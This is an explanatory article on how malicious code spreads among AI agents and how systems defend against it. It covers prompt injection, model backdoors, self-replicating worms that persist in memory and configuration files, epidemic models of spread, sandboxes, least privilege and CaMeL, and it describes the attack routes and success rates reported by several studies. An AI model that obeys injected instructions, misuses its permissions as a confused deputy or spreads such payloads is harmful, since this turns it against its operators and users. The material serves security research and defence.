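# How distributed AI systems resist malicious code: compartments, immune-style detection and their limits

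## What malicious code is in an AI system made of many parts

A distributed AI system consists of components that divide the work and exchange messages, files or model updates. A component can be any separable part, such as a machine, a memory store, a copy of a model, or an agent (a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a file system or a command line). Malicious code is anything an adversary inserts to make the system act against its operator. The adversary rarely has to break into every component, because components routinely pass material to one another.

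The problem is older than language models. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), the computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. In late 1983 he had released one on a shared Unix computer, with permission and under close control. In each of five trials, the virus gained all system rights in under an hour, averaging under 30 minutes. Cohen also proved two general results about viruses that still limit what defenders can guarantee.

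### Twenty agents and three forms of malicious code

In an example software team of 20 agents, one agent reads bug reports from the public, others plan, write, test and review code, and one publishes releases. All of them read and write a single shared memory store, where they keep notes on past decisions and errors. They communicate over one message channel, install outside libraries from one package source, and run on the same underlying model with different instructions. This sharing makes the team useful because when one agent notes down a fix, the other 19 can use it later, but a malicious note can reach them in the same way.

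Malicious code can enter this team as an ordinary program. A testing agent installs a package whose set-up script copies the team's passwords to an outside server. The script runs on the processor like any other software, and the language model may never see a line of it. (Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack, because the adversary corrupts something the team obtains from outside.)

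Malicious code can also enter as text. In a prompt injection, an agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its operator had given them. For example, a bug report might end with a paragraph telling any AI that reads it to add the reporter to the list of people who may approve code.

The adversary can also change the model. For example, someone tampers with the training data so that the model writes sound login code unless a certain customer's name appears in the task, in which case it leaves out a check. Behaviour that is trained into a model and stays dormant until a trigger appears is called a backdoor. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, groups backdoors with prompt injection as threats from outside adversaries and puts the spread of malicious information between agents in a separate class. The distinction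 matters for the twenty agents because they share a model. A backdoor in that model is in all of them from the first day without having spread, so cutting the message channel would not stop it.

One form of malicious code can lead to another. If an agent with command-line access obeys a malicious paragraph, it may download and run a malicious program, after which the attack is conventional.

### Why text can act as code

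A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the document it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to obey some parts of the sequence than others, but no mechanism forces it to treat the document only as information. Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software, where text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, trace both attacks to the mixing of instructions with data, but they think the comparison understates the danger of prompt injection. A database attack mostly stays in the database, while a prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to reach, and it can arrive in an image or a sound recording as well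 as in text. The same payload, meaning the malicious content as stored or sent, may also fail on one reading and work on the next. If a note in the shared memory succeeded on one reading in ten, and the readings were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 agents obeyed it would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

Cohen had written decades earlier that there is no basic difference between data and programs, because "information only has meaning in its interpretation". A mail server handles a bug report as data, but an agent with tools can follow the same text as a program. An attacker can therefore write that program without using a programming language.

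### From entry to transmission

Brodt and colleagues divide an attack of this kind into seven stages, including the jailbreak that overcomes a model's trained refusals and the remote channel through which an attacker sends new commands. Five stages are enough to describe how an attack spreads: entry, storage, re-reading, action and transmission.

The malicious bug report enters the system when the first agent reads it. That agent writes a summary that includes the malicious instruction into the shared memory. The memory entry is now a carrier, a stored item that holds a payload. An agent can later receive the payload by reading the entry, even if the attacker is no longer present.

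How often an agent re-reads the payload depends on the carrier. Brodt and colleagues distinguish content that is retrieved only when a search finds it relevant from memory that the application loads into every session, which is worse because it makes reactivation certain. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack of the second kind, in which the agent framework loads certain workspace files at every start and the model treats their contents as authoritative. Limiting memory gives little protection. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), the payload survives in a memory that drops its oldest entries by making the agent save it again repeatedly. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), on payloads that survive a restart in stored files, concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because a trusted agent can be compromised merely by opening an untrusted file, while traditional integrity rules mainly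 restrict who may alter trusted files.

The payload acts through permissions that the agent already holds, so it can make a reviewing agent approve code or a release agent publish it. If the payload is a self-replicating instruction, it also makes the agent pass it on. An infected agent was sound until the payload converted it, whereas an attacking agent is under the adversary's control from the start.

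*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows how much depends on the middle of this sequence. Its payload moves from a shared document into an agent's memory, and from there into new documents, disguised as a block of house style. When an agent's memory failed to keep the instruction, the agent never wrote the block and the spread stopped. The agents did check text that came back from an outside service, but they checked it against their own memory, which already held the malicious instruction, so the text passed.

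Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved storage or spread. Of the twelve from 2024, five involved storage and three involved spread to other agents, applications or users. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more of the seven stages, but in their introduction they give the figure as 15. Because they selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, the figures show what attackers can do against real products but give little indication of how often they do it.

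### The immune vocabulary

Much of the language of defence comes from immunology. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1998), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, compare the defence of ordinary computers to the body's immune system. Skin keeps most organisms out. Scavenger cells deal quickly and indiscriminately with much of what gets in, and a slower adaptive system produces white blood cells whose receptors each bind to a range of foreign shapes. The hard part is telling the body's own proteins (self) from foreign ones (non-self). By the estimates they cite, the body has about 10⁵ proteins of its own and must recognise some 10¹⁶ foreign ones, with only about 10⁸ different receptors in circulation at any moment. It copes by constantly replacing the receptors, discarding those that react to self (the source of a computing method called negative selection), and keeping those that have worked.

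In a machine, "self" is the behaviour the defender has recorded as normal, and "non-self" is any behaviour that departs from it. The other terms translate roughly as follows.

| Term | In the body | In a machine | In the team of 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Skin, mucous membranes | Input filters, sandboxes, permissions outside the model | The agent that reads public reports has no right to publish |
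| Recognition | Receptors that bind to foreign shapes | Known-attack signatures, alarms for unusual behaviour | An alert when a testing agent asks for passwords |
| Quarantine | No exact counterpart; the word comes from public health | Cutting a component's connections while the rest keeps working | One agent loses the channel and the memory store |
| Removal | Destruction of infected cells | Deleting payloads, restarting from a clean copy | A fresh agent and a cleaned memory store |
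| Memory | Long-lived cells that speed up the next response | Stored records of earlier attacks | A filter that recognises last week's bug report |

Newer proposals apply the scheme to language-model agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) likens inflammation to a state of alert in which the system adds layers of checking and accepts slower work until the threat has passed. In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a six-layer design. Its characteristic fault is blocking benign actions, and they call the share of benign actions blocked the autoimmunity rate. They suggest tolerating a rate of 1 to 5 per cent. If the twenty agents took 10,000 harmless actions a day, that would mean 100 to 500 wrongful stops. They describe the design as a conceptual framework without large-scale experiments. There are some measurements for immune memory. *AgentAntibody*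 (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often as the defence was in use, across three benchmarks and four underlying models.

The comparison with an immune system is imprecise in important ways. A body can lose millions of cells, which Somayaji and colleagues count as a strength. The team can easily restart an agent, but the shared memory holds work that exists nowhere else, so deleting it may do more damage than the infection did. Somayaji and colleagues also point out that an immune system's purpose is survival, which is only one of the concerns of computer security. For example, a leaked password remains exposed even after every agent is clean.

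AI systems also face a different kind of adversary from the body's. *Challenges in cybersecurity*, by Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, explains that parasites adapt by variation and selection, and that the body's random receptors make it hard for them to evolve around detection in advance. A human attacker, unlike a parasite, can read the framework's source code, rent the same model and rehearse until the payload works. Bodies also differ from one another, so a pathogen that defeats one may fail in the next, whereas the twenty agents share a model and probably its weaknesses. Schrom and colleagues think the two fields are more alike than they look, because both kinds of defence must limit the resources they use and avoid harming what they protect. Their example of failure is sepsis, in which inflammatory signals that help at one site build up in the blood and kill the patient. An alert that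 made all twenty agents stop work would be a milder failure of the same kind.

### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that perfect virus detection is impossible. The short proof begins by supposing that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given the text of any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" if the program would infect others or "clean" if it would not.

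The program CV, which Cohen calls "contradictory-virus", begins by running D on CV's own text. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing and does some harmless task. If D returns "clean", CV infects another program.

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies CV as clean, CV infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong about CV either way. Since D was supposed to be correct about every program, it cannot exist.

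Keeping the detector secret may stop a particular attacker from writing CV, but CV would still be possible, and D would still misclassify it. Watching what programs do instead of inspecting their text does not help either. Cohen's example is a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus exactly, even though it is working as intended. Similarly, an agent in the team that updates the standing instructions of the other nineteen performs the same operation as an infected one, and the difference is whether the operator wanted the update.

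The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but still allows detectors that are right about a great many. Cohen's sample virus marked infected files with the line 1234567, so a check for that line would stop it, but an attacker who knew of the check could change the mark to 123456. Cohen concluded that any particular virus can be detected and any particular detector can be evaded, and he was willing to accept both false alarms and misses in exchange for catching many viruses. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a problem that is impossible to solve in theory can still have solutions that work well in practice. Text instructions are harder to classify because a model's response varies. The same paragraph may infect one agent but not another, so the question of whether it would infect an agent may have only a probability for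 an answer.

### Why full containment costs sharing

A defender who cannot reliably recognise a virus can instead try to stop it from spreading. Cohen's other result, in the 1987 paper, identifies three conditions that together let an infection spread without limit. Users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and recipients can interpret what they receive as a program. The second condition means that a path from A to B and another from B to C make a path from A to C. When all three conditions hold, a virus can reach everyone on any chain of sharing that begins at its starting point. In the team of 20, it can reach every member in one step through the memory store.

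To contain a virus completely, a defender has to remove one of the conditions that let it spread. Limiting interpretation would mean using components that only perform fixed functions, such as displaying a file. That can suit a simple mail system, but an agent is useful because it can act on whatever it reads. The remaining options are to stop components from sharing information, which Cohen calls isolationism, or to restrict how they pass on what they receive.

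One of his schemes limits how many times information can be shared. Each act of sharing adds one to the information's count, and an output takes the highest count among its inputs. Above a set threshold, the information becomes unusable. For example, if a file with a count of 8 enters a process with a count of 2, the process's count rises to 9. The limit shortens the chains along which malicious code can spread, but it does not protect agents that share information directly, as all twenty agents do when they use a common memory store.

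Cohen also notes that tracking information flow exactly is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for large systems. Practical systems therefore overestimate how far information has spread. If the planning agent reads one public bug report, they treat everything it writes afterwards as suspect, along with whatever other agents write after reading that. Cohen expected such systems to become less and less usable for sharing and to move towards the isolation they were meant to avoid. In 1987 he regarded isolation as the only policy that anyone could prove safe.

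Every practical defence since then accepts either errors in detection or limits on sharing. A team of agents that relies on detection can keep sharing freely, but it will miss some payloads and raise false alarms. Separation works without recognising the payload, but some agents will lose access to notes that would have helped them.

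## Estimating how far one infection will spread

How much separation a system needs, or how accurate its detector must be, depends on how fast a payload would spread unchecked. Epidemiologists summarize this with the reproduction number, the average number of others that one infected individual infects before it recovers, while almost everyone else is still healthy. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below, so a defender can end an outbreak without blocking every transmission.

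### Agents that meet in pairs

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple version for language-model agents. In each round, the agents are randomly split into equal groups of questioners and answerers, then randomly paired across the groups. Only questioners can infect their partners. A questioner carrying the payload passes it to an uninfected answerer with probability β, the infection probability. Each infected agent recovers with probability γ each round, the recovery rate.

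Let r be the share of agents that carry the payload. A given pair consists of an infected questioner and a sound answerer with probability r(1 − r), so it produces a new infection with probability βr(1 − r). There is only one pair for every two agents, which halves the rate per agent. Recoveries meanwhile remove γr. In a large population, the infected share changes at the rate

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

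At the start r is tiny, so 1 − r is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (β/2 − γ)r. This is positive only if β is above the threshold of 2γ. At or below the threshold, the infection falls to zero from any starting point. Above it, growth slows as infected agents increasingly meet partners that already have the payload, and stops when new infections balance recoveries. Setting β(1 − r)/2 equal to γ gives the plateau, r = 1 − 2γ/β.

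The reproduction number in this model is β/2γ, because an infected agent asks the questions in half of its rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) states the same condition for later work on paired agents: the infection persists and grows if the chance of catching it exceeds twice the chance of recovering.

If β is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and one agent in 1,000 starts out infected, the infected share rises towards 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent, and reaches half that level after about 22 rounds. After 10 rounds only about 2 per cent of agents carry the payload, so someone watching the system would have little warning. The table shows the effect of barriers that lower β while γ stays at 0.1.

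| β | Reproduction number | Long-run infected share | Rounds to half of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 75% | 22 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 50% | 62 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% | 212 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 | – |

A barrier that fails to reach the threshold still gives operators much more time to notice an infection. At β = 0.25, the infection persists, but they have almost ten times as long to notice it. If a barrier only just reaches the threshold, one infection can still spread to many agents. Below the threshold, one infected agent leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, counting itself, where R is the reproduction number. That average is 4 agents at β = 0.15 but 20 at β = 0.19, enough to include every agent in the software team described earlier.

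The defender can also work on γ. With β left at 0.8, γ would have to reach 0.4, so that 40 per cent of infected agents recovered in every round. (Cowpox, a later defence, tries to speed up recovery by letting a cure pass between agents.)

The equation describes averages in a large population, but an outbreak that begins with one agent depends partly on chance. In a continuous-time version of the example, the chain of infections from the first agent dies out by chance with probability 2γ/β, or one in four. A single test in which nothing spread is therefore weak evidence of safety.

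### Hubs, mixed populations and timetables

Random pairing suits a population in which any agent can meet any other, but most agent systems have fixed connections. These can slow an infection, because an agent that keeps messaging the same three agents soon runs out of uninfected ones to infect. The IBM researchers Kephart and White brought network models to the study of computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). They also found a threshold for the infection rate, and concluded that an imperfect defence can prevent widespread infection as long as it keeps the rate below that threshold.

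Hubs, the components with many connections, have the opposite effect. A hub is more likely to catch the payload and passes it to more components, so its importance to the spread grows with roughly the square of its number of connections. For a randomly wired network, the approach in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001) puts the threshold at ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the average number of connections divided by the average of its square. The infection persists if the infection rate along one connection, divided by the recovery rate, exceeds this threshold, which large hubs can make very low.

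If 1,000 agents have five connections each, the threshold is 5/25, or 0.2. If 990 of them instead have four connections and the other ten have 100 each, the average number of connections barely changes, to 4.96, but the average square rises from 25 to about 116. The threshold falls to 0.043, so a payload nearly five times less infectious can persist. If those ten hubs could not transmit, no remaining agent would have more than four usable connections, and the threshold would rise to at least 0.25. In scale-free networks, the subject of the 2001 paper, the largest hubs gain connections as the network grows, and the threshold approaches zero.

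A hub can be a shared resource as well as an agent. In the team of 20, the shared memory store is the best-connected component, and once infected, it stays infected until someone cleans it.

Agents also differ in how readily they obey a payload, so averaging over them can mislead. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these differences with a next-generation matrix, a standard tool in epidemiology. Each entry is the expected number of infections that one infected agent of type a causes among agents of type b before it recovers. It equals the rate at which a sends material to b, times the chance that b adopts it, divided by a's recovery rate. The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue (its spectral radius), which is the factor by which infections multiply from one generation to the next once the mix of infected types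 has settled.

In a hypothetical system, half the agents are cautious and adopt a payload in 5 per cent of contacts, while the compliant half adopt it in 35 per cent. Each infected agent makes four contacts before it recovers. If all agents mix freely, the average adoption rate is 20 per cent, so the reproduction number is 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 and the infection dies out. If the two halves never exchange anything, the number falls to 0.2 among the cautious agents but rises to 1.4 among the compliant ones, where the infection can now sustain itself.

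The equation also fails when agents act on a timetable. If they all load the same memory file at nine in the morning, a payload saved at 8.59 can reach them all at once. An average contact rate does not reflect this, because it describes agents that meet one by one over many rounds.

There is still little direct evidence on these effects in language-model systems. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites one earlier study, NetSafe, in which the pattern of connections between agents affected how vulnerable the network was to several kinds of attack.

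### From email assistants to a million simulated agents

In 2024, Stav Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote *Computer Viruses*), Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave an early demonstration of a self-replicating instruction, Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes how it spread among email assistants that automatically index incoming messages and retrieve the relevant ones when drafting new mail. When an assistant retrieves a malicious message, the message can copy itself into the outgoing email, which the recipient's assistant then indexes.

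Morris II was designed in a way that made its spread depend on the assistant retrieving the poisoned message. *AgentWorm*, a paper on a later attack, reports that transmission stopped once the assistant's searches no longer returned that message, and that the attacker never gained lasting control of the assistant.

Gu and colleagues tested their equation on agents that exchange pictures. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. Each had a personality, a short chat history and an album of ten images. In each round, one agent chose an image from its album and sent it with a question to another agent, which replied and saved the image. The attackers had altered one image so that agents would tend to select it and then produce a specified harmful sentence.

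When one of 256 agents was infected at the start, about 23 per cent had produced the harmful sentence by round 8, 94 per cent by round 16 and nearly all by round 24. These agents gave short, similar replies, and more varied conversation slowed the spread by a round or two. Splitting the population between two models did not stop the spread, because the attackers had optimised the image against both.

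The largest run had about a million agents, and 96 per cent of them were producing the harmful output at round 22. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one, and the run still occupied eight graphics processors for nearly a month. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the equation gives 98 per cent at round 22 from that start, which agrees well with the result. From a single infected agent it gives only about 5 per cent at the same round, and the infection would need some 14 more rounds to catch up. Under the same ideal conditions, infecting a billion agents instead of a million would also take roughly 14 extra rounds, since the time grows with the logarithm of the population.

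Agents in this system recovered by losing old images. Each album dropped its oldest image when a new one arrived, so a smaller album meant a higher γ. In one set of tests, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents producing harmful output at round 16 from 85 to 44 per cent. The infection still reached 90 per cent, only about six rounds later.

When Gu and colleagues allowed only very slight changes to the image, it still passed from album to album at a high rate, but some outbreaks seemed to stall because the agents that held it no longer produced the exact sentence. Gu and colleagues use a separate symbol, α, for the chance of visible harm, and it does not appear in the threshold. A defence that lowers only α therefore makes an outbreak harder to see without reducing its size.

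### AgentWorm on an unmodified framework

The agents in those simulations only chatted. *AgentWorm*, which first circulated as *ClawWorm*, attacked an unmodified release of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an agent access to files, a command line and messaging services. The trial counts and success rates changed between versions of the paper, and the figures below are from the July 2026 version.

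The researchers ran several OpenClaw agents on one machine, each with its own files and settings, and let them communicate only through a simulated chat channel. After a scripted first infection, an infected agent had up to three attempts, each eight conversational turns long, to infect a newcomer. A trial counted as a success only if the newcomer wrote the payload into its core configuration file, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and passed the payload on during an ordinary conversation. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of three routes, three kinds of harm and five underlying models, and 63 per cent of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

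| Route | Success, all models | Lowest and highest model | Success per hop in chains | Average chain (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 37–73% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Add-on package ("skill") | 82% | 53–91% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Text sent directly | 55% | 31–96% | 74% | 3.0 |

Success rates varied more by route than by kind of harm, where they ranged from 57 to 69 per cent. Add-on packages were the most successful route overall, and four of the five models accepted them at least 87 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Attacks on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on the first attempt in 54 per cent of trials and within three attempts in 78 per cent, so the value of β depends on how many attempts one "contact" includes.

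The last two columns come from separate tests of 30 chains per route. A web page or a package reaches each new agent as the same stored file. Text sent directly passes through a language model at every hand-off, which weakens it. A coordinator's order becomes a colleague's suggestion, and the instructions grow vaguer. At the rates in the table, four hand-offs in a row would succeed about 30 per cent of the time for direct text and 85 per cent for packages. The equation doesn't account for this loss, because it uses the same β for the hundredth infection as for the first.

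The researchers then stopped the agents from running any command outside a short read-only list. The harmful action fell from 71 per cent of trials to zero, so the success rate, under the three-part definition, also fell to zero. Yet 75 per cent of agents still wrote the payload into their configuration (down from 79) and 70 per cent still passed it on (down from 76). The restriction covered only commands, and OpenClaw writes files through a different tool. The paper calls these infected agents asymptomatic carriers. An operator who judged the defence by the damage it prevented would have thought the worm was gone. In the terms of *Agent Smith*, the restriction reduced α to zero and left β almost unchanged.

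The agents did not recover by themselves either. In each of 90 further trials, the payload was still in the configuration file after five restarts.

*AgentWorm* also projects these rates onto 40,000 agents, each with five contacts per cycle. If operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents each cycle, the infected share settles at 95 to 97 per cent, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles at 37 to 58 per cent. These projections deserve much less weight than the trials. They treat an attack of up to 24 conversational turns as one contact, and the figure of five contacts is an assumption. The laboratory channel also had no human readers who might have noticed something odd, and little other traffic to distract an agent from the malicious message.

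### Spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* replaces the mixing assumption with a record of which assistant reads which shared document, because its assistants never talk to each other. It divides each infection into an encounter, when an uninfected assistant opens a contaminated document, and a conversion, when that assistant adopts the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, between 18 and 55 per cent of reads by uninfected assistants were encounters. A much higher share of encounters led to conversion.

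| Underlying model | Conversion after an encounter | Chance that a chain continues one more hop | Share infected in runs with 30 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% |

In the larger runs, which started with 30 assistants and three contaminated documents, each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. Cases rose almost linearly, by about one every two time steps, without the explosive middle phase that the paired-agent equation predicts. The infection can spread only as fast as users give their assistants contaminated files.

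The runs also support the theory of hubs. Just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Documents could also be hubs. One kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and the study attributes 22 of the 30 infections in that run to it. Resetting an assistant's memory raises γ for that assistant but leaves the document in place, so it can infect the same assistant again.

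### Estimating β and γ for a particular system

A designer can start with the contacts, which are the easiest part to measure. Logs of messages, file reads and memory searches show whose output reaches whom, and how often. Wu and colleagues distinguish the paths that material could take from those it actually takes. Logs show only the paths taken, so the designer also has to check permissions, because an attacker can use a path that nobody has used before.

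A harmless tracer can give a first estimate of β. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), the researchers planted a randomly generated codeword unrelated to the task, counted how many agents took it up in each round, and compared the curve with their model's prediction. They then fitted the model to records of real attacks, and report that it could reproduce the broad shape of those curves too. A codeword shows how readily text travels through a system, but the β of a real payload could be lower, because agents may refuse it, or higher, because it may instruct them to copy it. Staged attacks on an isolated copy of the system give a closer estimate.

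Estimating β, the chance that one contact passes on the infection, may take many staged attacks. Suppose each of the 20 agents writes notes that the other 19 read every round, and an infected agent goes unnoticed for ten rounds. Each infection then produces 190 contacts, so the reproduction number stays below 1 only if β is under about half a per cent. Fifty staged attacks without a success would not show this, because a β of up to 6 per cent would still be consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the reproduction number is below 1 would take about 570 failed attacks in a row, or about 60 if each note reached only two readers.

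To estimate γ, the designer divides 1 by the average number of rounds from infection to removal. Rebuilding every agent from a clean copy every ten rounds keeps that average at or below ten, so γ is at least 0.1. Given what happened in *AgentWorm*, an ordinary restart should not count as removal until a test shows that it removes the payload. Carriers such as memory entries and shared files need their own removal times, which may be far longer than those of the agents.

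Published safety scores cannot replace these measurements. Wu and colleagues gave agents a half-finished task in which a harmful step was already pending. The four models in their main comparison did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but went ahead with the pending harmful step 40 to 95 per cent of the time. As they point out, even the higher figures are not spread rates, because the test does not measure whether the agent would pass the behaviour on. Rates of harm and spread can differ widely, as in *AgentWorm*, where the carriers took no harmful actions but had a transmission rate of 70 per cent.

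Values measured on one system also do not carry over reliably to another. An adapted version of AgentWorm succeeded in 57 per cent of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, compared with 91 per cent for the corresponding route on OpenClaw with the same model. Newer models are not reliably safer. In *Agent Smith*, plain-text injections infected none of the 2023-era agents, whereas in *AgentWorm*, text sent directly infected one of the 2026 models 96 per cent of the time. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model that is better at following instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions more reliably.

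The measured β also depends on how hard the attacker has tried. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its attack separately for each model, and needed 4,002 development runs on GPT-5.6 Luna before the payload spread well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, the payload was getting past the first assistant only about a fifth of the time. Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage, so a designer who stopped testing there would have recorded a low infection probability for both models.

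## Dividing the system into compartments

Designers can lower the reproduction number without measuring β precisely by reducing how many contacts an infected component makes. Compartments are meant to limit these contacts. A compartment is a group of components whose exchanges with the rest of the system must follow rules enforced outside the models. A payload that changes a model's behavior still cannot edit a firewall that the model has no access to.

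If the team of 20 splits into groups of five, each with its own memory store, an infected agent makes 40 contacts in ten rounds instead of 190. The infection then dies out if β is below 2.5 per cent, rather than about half a per cent. The gain can disappear if the groups still share a message channel, a password or a disk. The designer has to decide which components may share a machine, a memory, a credential and a channel. It makes sense to start with the machine, because two agents that can read each other's disks do not really have separate memories or credentials.

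### From the machine to the channel

Programs that run under one user account on one computer can normally read and change each other's files. A process sandbox prevents this by having the operating system block access to any file, network address or system function that isn't on a set list. Sandboxes add little overhead, but those on one computer usually share a kernel (the core of the operating system), and a flaw in the kernel can let malicious code escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than sandboxes.

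*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an unmodified coding agent inside a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, with a monitor at its edge. The agent can work on its project folder, but its changes go into a separate layer that the monitor can later apply or discard. Its network requests pass through a proxy that decrypts them. The monitor sees the same file operations and network requests whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it has just written. Monitoring added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. The monitor controls what leaves the machine regardless of why the agent sent it, so the confinement also holds for an agent with a backdoored model, as long as nothing escapes the virtual machine.

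With the machines separate, the designer can set reading and writing rights for each memory store. For example, the agent that reads public bug reports might write to a store that only the planning agent reads. Each agent also needs its own access token with its own permissions. If all twenty agents share one token, the bug-report agent can publish releases, regardless of its instructions. Separate tokens prevent that and let an operator cut off one agent without stopping the others.

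A channel can also restrict which way messages travel and what form they take. If the bug-report agent can send only a component name, a version number and a severity score, it has much less room to pass on an instruction than it would with free text. But the planning agent also loses the reporter's description of the bug, which is the kind of loss that Cohen's result on sharing predicts.

### Least privilege

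Under the principle of least privilege, each component receives only the permissions it needs. This limits the damage from an infected agent, but the agent can still misuse the permissions it has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where an injected prompt can cause the agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own legitimate authority on someone else's behalf.

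Narrower permissions help, but they tend to block legitimate work that nobody anticipated. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of permitted payments cut the share of harmless banking tasks that agents completed from 100 to 80 per cent, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models in that small test already resisted the attack unaided, so the list made them less useful without reducing the attack's success. Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, showed a similar weakness in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), preserving 93.7 per cent of useful work on one set of tasks but only 69.2 per cent on another.

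Permissions also have to cover work that agents hand to one another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets rules for this and reports that no attacks succeeded against either its system or Progent in a matched comparison. Under attack, the two systems completed similar shares of tasks, about 59 and 60 per cent in banking.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The confused deputy problem arises because one model both reads untrusted text and chooses actions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return answers.

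An instruction hidden in a document can then no longer add an action, but it can still corrupt the information that a legitimate action uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case in which the quarantined model follows an injection and quotes private notes in a reply. The privileged model's plan already included sending the reply, so the notes leak without any step outside the plan.

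CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its operation in detail. In the team of 20, suppose a user asks an agent to tell the person who filed bug report 512 that the bug is fixed. The privileged model, having seen only this request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

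```
report = read_bug_report(512)
address = ask_reader("Find the reporter's email", report)
send_email(address, "This bug is fixed.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program:

1. It fetches the bug report and stores the text in the variable `report`. It attaches labels recording the source of the text and who may read it.
2. It passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an email address. Because the address came from the report, it inherits the report's labels.
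3. Before sending the email, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the recipient, the message and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the report contains an instruction to add the reporter to the list of people who may approve code, the list stays the same because the program has no line that changes it. The worst the quarantined model can do is return the wrong address. The policy might let the program send a harmless notice to an address from a public report, but not a password.

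### What CaMeL costs

The most recent tests use versions of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, left the policies off and divided each task among several agents, so their figures reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading.

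| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, policies on | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 0.4% | 87.0% → 40.4% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 26.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, policies off | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
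| | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |

The security result also held when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In the same comparison, Progent let 24 attacks through but completed 59 tasks.

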